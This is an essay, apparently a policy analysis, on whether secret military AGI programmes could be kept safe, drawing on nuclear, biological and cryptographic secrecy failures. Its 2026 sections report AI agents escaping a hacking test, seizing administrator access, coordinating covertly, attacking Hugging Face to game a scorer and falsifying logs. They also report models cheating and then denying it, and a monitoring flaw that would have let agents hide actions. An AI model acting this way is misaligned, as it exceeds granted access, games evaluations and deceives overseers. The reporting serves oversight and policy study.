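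An engineer in a compartmentalised AI programme could be in the same position as those technicians. If nobody has told her that an earlier model hid its mistakes from testers, she may treat an odd result as a software bug and delete it.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected an explosion equal to about 6 million tons of TNT, but got 15 million.

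The bomb's designers had made a mistake about its fuel, which contained two forms of lithium. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers expected lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium, to contribute little. But the fast neutrons in the explosion broke lithium-7 into helium and tritium and released another neutron each time. The bomb therefore had much more tritium than they had planned for, and more neutrons to split the uranium around it.

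Open publication would have improved the chance of finding the lithium error. University laboratories could fire fast neutrons at lithium, but few people outside the programme knew that the result mattered. It is hard to say by how much the chance would have improved, because the programme already employed many of the world's best nuclear physicists. Having two weapons laboratories did not make its forecasts reliable either, and a bomb that Livermore designed for the same series of tests produced only about a tenth of its expected yield.

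Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands to the east and on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, which was outside the danger zone the Americans had announced. The Navy evacuated more than 200 islanders two to three days later. Many had burns or lost hair, and some later developed thyroid disease. All 23 fishermen fell ill, and one died that September. A correct prediction of the yield would have justified a larger danger zone. But the officials in charge had not moved the islanders beforehand, and they went ahead after learning that the winds had become less favourable. More caution could have reduced the harm even with the wrong yield estimate.

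The United States would not tell Japanese doctors exactly what was in the ash because it reasonably feared that the answer might reveal how the bomb worked. Japanese scientists analysed the ash themselves and found uranium-237, which forms when fast neutrons hit ordinary uranium. The physicist Joseph Rotblat worked out from this that much of the explosion came from a uranium casing, and he published his conclusion in 1955. Withholding the information made the doctors' work harder and protected the design for only about a year.

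An AI programme would face a similar choice after a serious accident. Hospitals, banks or other laboratories might need to know how a model had broken into their computers, but telling them would reveal some of what the model could do.

### Leningrad's warning to Chernobyl

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 was an RBMK, a Soviet design descended from reactors that made plutonium for weapons. The first large RBMK was at Leningrad, in a plant run by the ministry that built the country's nuclear weapons, whereas Chernobyl belonged to the civilian energy ministry.

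In November 1975 part of the Leningrad reactor's core overheated and released radioactive material. The organisations running the plants exchanged little information, so Chernobyl's operators did not know what had caused the accident, according to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by safety advisers to the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency. A fuel failure at Chernobyl in 1982 also exposed weaknesses in the reactor design, but engineers made few changes after either accident.

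The RBMK reactor had two faults that made each other worse. The water that cooled the core also absorbed some neutrons. If more of it boiled, the steam absorbed fewer neutrons, so the power could rise and boil still more water. The other fault was in the control rods, which operators lowered into the core to slow the reaction. Each rod had graphite hanging below the part that absorbed neutrons, and when the rod was fully raised, 1.25 metres of water lay beneath the graphite. Lowering the rod pushed this water aside, so the reaction at the bottom of the core could speed up before it slowed down. In an emergency, the rods took 18 seconds to insert fully.

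On 26 April 1986, Chernobyl's operators were running a test at low power with almost all the control rods raised. They knew of a rule about the minimum number of rods to keep in the core, but thought it only helped them spread the power evenly and did not know that breaking it made the reactor much less stable. They also had no quick way to check the number, because the computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes. When they lowered the rods to shut the reactor down, the graphite attached to them probably triggered the final surge in power.

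The history of the rod fault suggests that a full account of the Leningrad accident would not have saved Chernobyl. Engineers found the fault in 1983 at Ignalina, an RBMK plant in Lithuania. The chief designer told the other plants about it and promised to change the design, but did not. He also proposed limits on how far operators could raise the rods, but nobody imposed them. Many people in the industry apparently thought the dangerous conditions would never occur. The Chernobyl plant's own history, *Reasons and scale of the accident*, also records that the reactor's shortcomings were known long before 1986 and that plans existed to upgrade it.

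Passing on information was therefore not enough, because someone also needed the authority to restrict the reactors until engineers had fixed them. The IAEA advisers thought that independent technical review, combined with a rule that reviewers must approve safety changes, would have made the accident much less likely. The Soviet regulator was not independent and could not resist pressure to keep producing electricity. Public criticism might have strengthened it, but Soviet citizens had little chance to criticise faults they had never heard of.

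Outsiders also made mistakes when they had to rely on an official account. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts blamed an unlikely series of rule violations by the operators and left out the problem with the rods. The agency's advisers found this plausible. Many foreign commentators did too, according to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine. The advisers later withdrew several of the accusations because some of the supposed violations had not broken any rule.

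But the Soviet experts had also brought data to Vienna, and foreign analysts used it to simulate the Chernobyl accident. Some found that steam alone could not easily explain how fast the power had risen, so they suggested the control rods as another cause. Soviet experts acknowledged the rods' effect in 1987. The foreign analysts had at first accepted the Soviet explanation, but outside scrutiny uncovered the fault about a year after they got the data. Outside examiners of a secret AI programme could also be misled if they saw only its summaries and not its raw test results.

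### People nobody warned

Secrecy can do the most obvious damage after an accident. On 29 September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a secret plutonium plant near Kyshtym in the Urals. The tank's cooling system had failed, and the waste had dried out and heated up until it exploded chemically. About a tenth of the radioactive material drifted in a plume some 300 kilometres long.

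Soviet officials moved about 1,100 people out of the nearest villages within roughly ten days, without telling them the real reason. They eventually moved about 10,000, but most of them waited eight months or longer and in the meantime ate food grown on contaminated land. An outside inspection might have found the faulty cooling system. A warning to residents would almost certainly have reduced the harm, because they could have stopped eating local food and drinking local milk at once.

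The exiled Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev mentioned the disaster in a British magazine in 1976, and the head of Britain's atomic energy authority dismissed his story as rubbish. Medvedev then found evidence in Soviet scientific journals, where ecologists had published studies of plants and animals in heavily contaminated lakes and forests without explaining how the contamination got there. He compared the species, dates and amounts of radioactivity to work out roughly where and when the accident had happened. The Soviet government admitted the accident in 1989.

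The CIA had known about an accident in the area since around 1960 but had not told the public. The law professor Sudha Setty observes that American officials also used secrecy to conceal malfunctions at home, particularly where nuclear sites had harmed people and the environment. Her comments appear in *Roundtable Review 15-11*, a discussion of Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023).

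In April 1979, anthrax escaped from an army laboratory at Sverdlovsk, in the Urals, that was separate from Biopreparat. Soviet officials blamed the resulting deaths on infected meat, and the KGB took away hospital records.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, led a team that visited the city in 1992 and 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), the team's paper, identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died. The team interviewed families to find out where the victims had been during the day, and mapped those places. Most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres south from the laboratory. Farther along the same line, farm animals had died in villages up to about 50 kilometres away.

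Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on Monday 2 April, shortly before the first people fell ill. Infected meat would not have produced such a pattern. Tissue samples that two local pathologists had hidden from the KGB also showed that victims had breathed the bacteria in. Meselson's team estimated that the escaped spores might have weighed less than a gram.

Many victims did not fall ill until nine or ten days after the leak, and a few took as long as six weeks. Antibiotics can prevent anthrax in people who have breathed in spores but don't yet have symptoms. If the army had told local doctors on the day of the leak, the doctors could probably have saved many of the 66 people who died. Instead, they had to identify the disease from the bodies of the first victims. Later in April the authorities began to vaccinate people in the affected district, but by then many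 of the victims had already died.

Ken Alibek, the former deputy head of Biopreparat, heard that a worker had removed a clogged air filter and the next shift had started the machinery without replacing it. If this second-hand account is right, better handovers between shifts could have prevented the leak without any outside scrutiny. International inspections might also have prevented it, because the Soviet Union could hardly have shown inspectors a factory that broke its treaty obligations.

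Open laboratories have fatal leaks too. In 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham in England, caught the disease and died. Health officials announced the outbreak and vaccinated more than 500 people who might have been exposed. Only Parker's mother caught the disease from her, and she recovered. Smallpox spreads from person to person, unlike inhaled anthrax, so British officials had a stronger reason to act quickly. Even so, openness probably helped more after the accident than before it.

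Warnings after an accident may be less useful for AI, because they might come too late to stop an AGI that could already evade its makers. Finding the mistake beforehand would therefore be very important. But if a dangerous model copied itself to computers outside the programme, their owners could disconnect them only if somebody told them in time. AI companies have published accounts of some of their own incidents in 2026, partly for this reason.

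### Would a bomb set fire to the air?

Secret programmes have sometimes found serious mistakes, or ruled them out, without help from the public. In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer held a small secret meeting of physicists in Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. Edward Teller suggested that the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough heat to cause more, the burning might spread throughout the atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon found that some of Teller's assumptions were wrong.

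Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller later set out the calculation in a secret report, LA-602. The air would keep burning only if fusion produced energy faster than the hot gas lost it as radiation. They chose assumptions that favoured fusion and still found that the gas would lose energy faster than fusion produced it at every temperature they considered, so the reaction would die out. But they said the argument was complex and lacked enough experimental support, and they recommended further work.

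This is good evidence that people in a crash programme can take a catastrophic risk seriously. One of the programme's physicists raised the danger, another challenged him, and their director did not treat the question as disloyal. Their conclusion was also correct. But LA-602 dates from August 1946, a year after the first atomic test, so the physicists relied on earlier versions of the argument before the test. The rest of humanity had no say in whether the remaining doubt was small enough to go ahead.

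In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to human survival, compares this calculation with Castle Bravo. The American weapons programme was right about nitrogen and wrong about lithium, although similar people worked on both questions. Two cases are too few to show how often such groups are wrong, but they suggest that a catastrophic risk needs a larger margin of safety than the experts' confidence alone would justify.

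Physicists could also calculate the answer to the nitrogen question before the test, because they knew roughly how much energy each fusion would release and how a hot gas loses heat. AI researchers have no comparable calculation, so internal reviewers would have less to check their judgement against.

### What the NSA knew about ciphers

IBM and the NSA designed the Data Encryption Standard to resist an attack called differential cryptanalysis, then kept the attack secret. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and compares the results. In a weak cipher, some differences between the results appear more often than they should, which reveals parts of the secret key.

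The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the method and published it around 1990. They found that breaking the standard this way would take about 140 trillion chosen messages, which was hardly practical. The part of the cipher that IBM would not explain made the cipher stronger, though many outsiders had suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness there.

Outsiders were right about a different weakness, the cipher's short key. In 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman warned that a large organisation could build a machine to try every possible key. The NSA had pressed for the shorter key. In 1998 a civil-liberties group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, built such a machine for less than $250,000 and found a key in under three days.

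Keeping differential cryptanalysis secret also left other people's ciphers vulnerable to it. In 1987 engineers at the Japanese telephone company NTT introduced the FEAL cipher, apparently without knowing about the attack. Biham and Shamir later broke its standard version with about 2,000 chosen messages. The NSA wanted to read foreign messages, which gave it a reason to stay silent, but its silence harmed the companies that used weak ciphers.

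The same could happen with AI safety. A secret programme that discovered why models deceive their testers might correct its own model and classify the explanation, leaving the fault in the models of every company and allied government. This would make the programme safer, but it might not make the world safer unless the programme had replaced all other developers.

### The flaw in the Clipper chip

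In 1993 the US government proposed that Americans encrypt their telephone calls with the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed. The chip would keep conversations private from everyone except the government, which would hold a copy of each chip's key and could use it with legal authorisation. The chip's cipher, Skipjack, was classified.

Each chip started a conversation by sending a block of data that identified the chip and contained the conversation's key in a form only the government could unlock. To stop users from sending a false block, the receiving chip tested a 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated from the rest of the data, and would not work if the checksum was wrong.

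Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, experimented with an early device that used the same system. In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), he showed that the 16-bit checksum was too short, because a random block had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. At about 38 milliseconds per attempt, a computer would find a false block that worked in about 42 minutes on average. The user could then encrypt messages with the government's own strong cipher, and the government could not read them.

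Waiting 42 minutes was inconvenient for a telephone call but less of a problem for stored files or email, and a user could prepare false blocks in advance. Companies and civil-liberties groups already opposed the Clipper chip, and few people wanted to buy a telephone that the government could listen to, so the flaw was not the main reason it failed. But Blaze found the flaw before the system came into wide use, when it was still easy to abandon.

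He did this without learning how Skipjack worked. He needed only a working device, a description of the data it sent and the freedom to publish. A military AI programme could similarly let outsiders attack the system that monitors its model while keeping its training methods secret. The testers would still learn something about the model's abilities, and the programme would have to let them publish embarrassing results.

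A year earlier, the government had given five cryptographers access to Skipjack. Like the physicists on the Drell panel, they could examine classified material without working for the programme. They reported no significant risk that anyone would find a shortcut to break the cipher, and they seem to have been right. After the NSA published Skipjack in 1998, academics soon found an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling, but not on the full cipher. The reviewers' published report covered only the cipher, and they had planned to study the rest of the Clipper system later. The flaw that Blaze found was in the checksum.

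## Could a small group of cleared researchers align an AI?

People trying to align an AGI in secret would have a harder job than the five cryptographers who reviewed Skipjack, because they would not know which faults to look for. They might need many more colleagues, or colleagues who were independent of the programme.

### Kokotajlo's case against secret training

Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and later co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, thinks a small group would probably fail. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he guesses that companies usually announce a new capability three to nine months after they first have it. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to wait longer, because they will fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a shutdown. Secrecy will also become easier as AI does more of the research and fewer people need to know.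 Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for finding out whether the newest systems were aligned.

An equally small group would judge the researchers' warnings. Kokotajlo expects it to consist of company leaders and a few officials close to the president. They might have to decide, for example, whether to spend time and money retraining a system so that people could monitor its thinking, even though the system had behaved well so far. The White House would hesitate to consult many outside experts, since any of them might leak. Employees would also find it harder to raise the alarm, because a president who already backed the project would probably regard a whistleblower as a traitor.

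Kokotajlo's argument also depends on how misaligned systems might fail. Some misbehave openly, but others might try to stop their makers from noticing or correcting the fault. If such a system were more capable than its overseers, a single failure could be catastrophic. He compares AI with SpaceX's Starship rocket. Its engineers can simulate a flight using well-tested physics, and the rocket still kept exploding, but each time they could find the fault and try again. AI researchers have no comparable laws for predicting what goals a model will learn. Kokotajlo concludes that secret development would most likely produce a misaligned AGI that its overseers believed was aligned.

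He used to think openness was more dangerous because it would start a race that a careless developer might win. He now believes developers are already racing about as hard as they can. He also expects the Chinese government to find out about a secret American project even if the American public does not, much as Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. He says he is not confident about any of this.

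Kokotajlo's compromise would keep a model's weights secret, so that terrorists could not run it, but make much else public. Developers would publish their best internal test scores and a safety case, which is a written, evidence-based argument that a system is not dangerous. Employees could criticise the safety case in public without asking permission. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to models that the developer was using only internally. He estimates that measures like these would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. He accepts that some dangerous people would also learn about new capabilities sooner.

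### The warnings OpenAI had before July

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a closed test environment at OpenAI, which was measuring how well they could hack, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on a research model that only a small number of OpenAI staff used, so the case is close to the situation Kokotajlo describes.

OpenAI published a history of the warnings in August. In May, agents that could not complete their training tasks had begun leaving notes for each other in Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI let them use. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using this message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to agents in a hacking test, recognised the message board, and advised that the test could continue.

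The agents' heavy use of the store crashed it on 4 July. Investigators then found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the store offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. A day later, agents set up a new message board, which they later used in the attack.

OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the message board, and that some early signals could have led to a quicker response. This gives some support to Kokotajlo's worry about who judges the warnings, because insiders had the evidence weeks before the attack and a few of them decided it was not serious enough to stop the test. The case shows that a small group can misjudge a warning, but not how much secrecy adds to the problem, since these people were not working under military secrecy. Compartmentalisation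 would probably have made it even harder for the May team's observation to reach the people on call in June.

The attack came to light only through an outside company. Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July, and OpenAI wrote to it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, after a separate alert, the two companies compared notes. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the breach. Hugging Face's investigation had also found OpenAI's server name. A secret programme would have struggled to compare notes this way, since asking about the breach could reveal that the programme existed.

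### What three outsiders found

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, to examine how the agents had behaved. Two METR employees and one from Redwood did the work and described it in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had already told a security conference in early August that its agents had collaborated, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

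The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. People had previously believed that one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

They also gave a different account of the agents' motive. OpenAI's report, published on the same day, described the agents as trying to find or steal solutions. In the test, each agent had to break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Many of the tasks were impossible. METR found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking in. But they wrongly expected the scoring program to read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained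 by cheating, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

The evidence about motive is good but imperfect. Based on the written reasoning of 100 of the agents, an AI tool classified about 60 as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' work. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully. If the classifications are right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the main reason for the attack, because most of the agents were trying to deceive the scorer.

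Some agents had learned to falsify their own records by appearing to run one command while running another. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained such falsifications, all of which seemed to be small tests. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs. The investigators also searched for agents that had considered alerting a person and found between three and six, none of which alerted anyone.

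OpenAI limited the investigation to dates it chose and seven agreed questions, which did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether the planned repairs would work. The outsiders could therefore describe the failure much better than they could explain it. OpenAI's own report also omits the exact instructions the company gave the agents, as Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

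### The access they needed

The investigators planned a single visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice because they had questions about what was missing from their data.

| Visit, 2026 | Transcripts they had | What they could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Too little for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | These agents accounted for only a minority of the relevant activity |
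| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Some records were false, and hundreds of agents had worked on shared projects |

They discovered the falsified records only on the third visit. If OpenAI had stopped after the first, the public would have received an independent report that missed one of the most worrying findings, and outsiders could not easily have detected the omission.

The transcripts included the agents' raw reasoning, the text a model writes while working out what to do. The investigators also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and used about $400,000 worth of free computing to analyse the data. They never ran the main model behind the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

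This incident shows a weakness in Kokotajlo's compromise. Ten thousand researchers who could query the model would still have lacked the internal records that revealed the falsifications, and would probably have learned less about the incident than the three people who had those records.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty and removed details of how the main model was trained. METR stood by its conclusions. But it acknowledged that it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of its editing. A military programme would have more power over its examiners, because it could take away their clearances.

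### What the UK's testers found

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in November 2023, tests models from several companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Such testing requires early access to the models, and sometimes to versions with their safeguards switched off.

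In July it published a test of whether five frontier models would cheat on hacking tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five did, and that most did not admit it when asked. Asking a model whether it has behaved well is therefore a poor check. One company's safety team would also struggle to compare models across rival companies, since it usually cannot examine its competitors' unreleased models.

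These results partly support Kokotajlo's claim that AIs hide some of their failures. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to deceive an automatic scorer, but they often stated the plan openly in their written reasoning, and the investigators found little sign of attempts to deceive people. A small team that read the reasoning could have caught them. A model that concealed its plans in its reasoning too would be much harder to catch, and nobody has shown that current models do this on a large scale. But smaller incidents are common. The Decoder reported in July that METR had documented dozens across all the major AI companies.

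The institute's hardest hacking test is a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which has strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network's research systems in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. In April AISI had been testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a small, weakly defended network, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

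The Zero Energy result concerns capability more than alignment, and it has limits. OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security staff were defending the network, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended. The public knows about these limits because the institute published them. The institute had built the network with a private security company, and the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, helped review the design. An intelligence agency can therefore contribute to outside scrutiny without keeping the results secret.

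### Do governments treat outside experts as a risk?

AISI has no legal power to demand models, and its access to them became uncertain in 2026. In September news organisations reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. AISI wrote that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. AISI has since received other new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

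If those reports are accurate, the White House was willing to keep a close ally's experts away from commercial models, and it would probably be stricter with military ones. Kokotajlo's prediction that officials will treat outside experts as a security risk therefore looks sound, at least for foreign experts.

Outsiders can also create risks. In August AISI disclosed that agents in one of its own hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest tests and tightened its controls on internet access (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Each extra organisation that tests a dangerous model is another place it might escape from. This is a reason to let outsiders work on the developer's premises, as METR did, though OpenAI's own controls had failed weeks earlier.

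### Could a classified community check itself?

Kokotajlo's few dozen people are the safety staff of one company's secret project, but a government could clear thousands. American nuclear weapons scientists already review one another's classified work, and teams from Los Alamos and Livermore assess each other's warheads every year. The government also consults JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with clearances. In 2006 JASON examined the laboratories' research on ageing plutonium and agreed that the cores of most warheads would last at least a century, and the government published a summary.

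A large classified community could therefore catch many ordinary errors. It would have more trouble catching errors in AI, which researchers understand less well than warheads. It would also have difficulty recruiting, because the United States normally gives clearances only to its own citizens and many researchers at American AI companies are foreign. Compartmentalisation could leave a programme of thousands with only a few people who knew enough to question its safety case.

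Letting vetted outsiders into the programme would help with some of this. METR and Redwood tried such an arrangement at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Each sent one researcher, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. The researchers used OpenAI's devices, which stayed in the building, and could see its internal code and documents. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring system. OpenAI says it has corrected the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

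A military programme could copy nearly all of that arrangement, which is the best recent evidence that a closed project can benefit from outside scrutiny without publishing its methods. But OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had removed. If OpenAI had ignored the findings, outsiders might never have known.

Access of this kind is still limited, even at companies that promise it. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

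A secret programme should be compared with how companies actually behave, and they can be slow to disclose failures. OpenAI's staff saw the message board in May, but the company first described it publicly in August. Late disclosure was also an issue in the Australian Medicare case, which involved an OpenAI agent and reached the news in September. A classified programme with strong internal reviewers might correct a fault sooner than a company that stayed silent. However, the public did eventually find out about both OpenAI cases.

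### How much would more reviewers help?

Kokotajlo does not explain how he arrived at his estimate of 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower. The benefit would depend on how hard the faults were to find. In an invented example, each reviewer works independently and has either a 1% or a 0.01% chance of noticing a particular fault. If *n* reviewers each have a chance *p* of noticing it, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

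| Reviewers | Easier fault (1% each) | Harder fault (0.01% each) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 95% | 3% |
| 30,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

Ten times as many reviewers, or 300, is enough to find the easier fault, and a state could clear that many. Finding the harder fault would take about 30,000, close to Kokotajlo's upper estimate, which no secret programme could easily match. But far fewer people than that now work full time on alignment, so most of the reviewers would have to come from other fields and might be less likely to notice the fault.

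The model overstates the advantage of large groups because it assumes that reviewers do not share blind spots. It also assumes that a fault is solved once somebody notices it, which OpenAI's experience in May and June shows is too optimistic. Thousands of reviewers would also raise many false alarms. Kokotajlo accepts that the same small group would still make the decisions, but he hopes that public criticism would at least expose its members to a wider range of views.

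### Can automated researchers replace outsiders?

A secret programme might make up for its small staff by using AI systems as alignment researchers. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that automated researchers had mitigated ten alignment failures. If such results hold up, a cleared team with enough computing power could do much of the work of fixing failures without outside colleagues. But someone has to recognise a failure before asking the AI systems to fix it, and secrecy is harmful mainly because it leaves failures unrecognised.

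AI systems that look for failures did less well in the Hugging Face investigation. The three investigators could not read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis in six days. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR judged that a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that people alone could not have done the work in the time available.

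The tool was also biased in favour of the agents it was examining. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the tool's analysis did not make clear that the code was malicious. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

A secret programme that used copies of its own model to check that model would have the same problem, with fewer people to notice it. It could reduce the risk by using a different developer's model for the check, or an older model that it trusted more, but either might miss faults that a more capable model would find.

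### Secret capabilities, public alignment methods

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* proposes a different compromise from Kokotajlo's. States would keep their methods for making models more capable secret, but publish their alignment methods, including training code, safety tests and the results of attempts to make models misbehave. A published method for detecting deception, for example, would make rivals' systems safer too. The state that found it would supposedly keep its lead, because the method would not help anyone train a larger model.

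Military agencies would not volunteer for this, so legislatures would have to compel them. An independent authority would decide what counted as an alignment method, and international inspectors would check compliance.

One objection is that many alignment methods also make models more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers developed the technique partly to make AI follow human intentions, but it also made chatbots much more useful, so a rival would have gained a great deal from it. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

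According to the proposal, methods differ in how much they reveal about building a stronger model. Safety tests and monitoring tools reveal little, so states could publish them almost in full. For methods in between, states could remove the most sensitive details or accept a small loss of advantage. This is reasonable for something like AISI's cheating test, which revealed a failure to the public without revealing how to train the models.

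The argument is less convincing for the causes of a failure. OpenAI had trained the main model in the Hugging Face attack to be persistent and to work with other agents. Those traits made it useful but also contributed to the attack. A full explanation would have to describe that training, but OpenAI withheld some details to protect its intellectual property. A military programme would have even more reason to withhold them. Armies also want AI systems that reliably follow instructions, so a general might regard a good alignment method as a military advantage and refuse to share it.

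Publishing a method would not show whether the secret programme used it. When OpenAI retested its models after the attack on Hugging Face, it found that the instructions and controls in its public products could cut the models' tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold. The agents that carried out the attack had been running without these safeguards.

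## What would a military owner want an AI to do, and to refuse?

Before a secret programme can look for faults in an AI, its owner has to decide what counts as a fault. A company usually wants its chatbot to refuse to help kill someone, but an army buys some systems to help it kill, and may regard the same refusal as a malfunction. A military owner could therefore change what alignment researchers are aiming for, as well as their chances of achieving it.

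### Why armies want weapons that obey

The hopeful argument is that armies care about control more than most customers do, because a weapon that ignores its operators can kill its own side. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries, which can identify and attack targets automatically, mistook a British and an American jet for enemy missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. Accidents like these give an army its own reason to pay for AI that stops when told to.

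American policy reflects that interest. On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued a memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). According to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), it tells agencies to make sure their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Most alignment researchers would want AI to have these properties too.

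But this incentive works best for failures that commanders can see. If a drone attacks the wrong convoy, somebody will investigate. An AGI that obeyed every order until it could evade control would look like an excellent weapon up to that moment.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rules for autonomous weapons are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action from an operator. Designers must make sure that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when a weapon uses force, which could mean choosing the area, the time and the kind of target beforehand. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot.

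Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised that phrase as ambiguous. The phrase dates from the first version of the directive in 2012. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that American diplomats have built their position in United Nations talks around it.

The testing rules require engineers to test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and to look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or request input from the operator. Operators need a clear way to switch it off. Before troops receive the weapon, engineers must show that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

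A Pentagon directive requires three senior officials to approve most fully autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three to approve them again before troops use them. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as supervised guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent, but not the testing rules. The directive provides for careful review but no outside scrutiny. All the reviewers work for the Pentagon, and the group that advises them admits only federal employees and serving members of the armed forces.

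Its exemptions would matter even more to a secret AGI programme. The directive does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities or to systems that are not weapons. It would not have covered the hacking agents that broke into Hugging Face if they had belonged to the Pentagon, and it would not cover an AGI that planned campaigns or did research. It also does not bind the CIA, as the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* pointed out.

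The June memorandum gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive, and required it to review the new version every year. The White House wants the update to favour AI systems that "respect the chain of command". It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update.

### Training for deception, force and speed

One concern is that an AI that planned military operations would need to be good at deception, since soldiers lawfully deceive their enemies with decoys, feints and false radio messages. Alignment researchers try to keep models from deceiving people, so a military laboratory would have to teach a model to deceive in some settings while preventing it from doing so in others.

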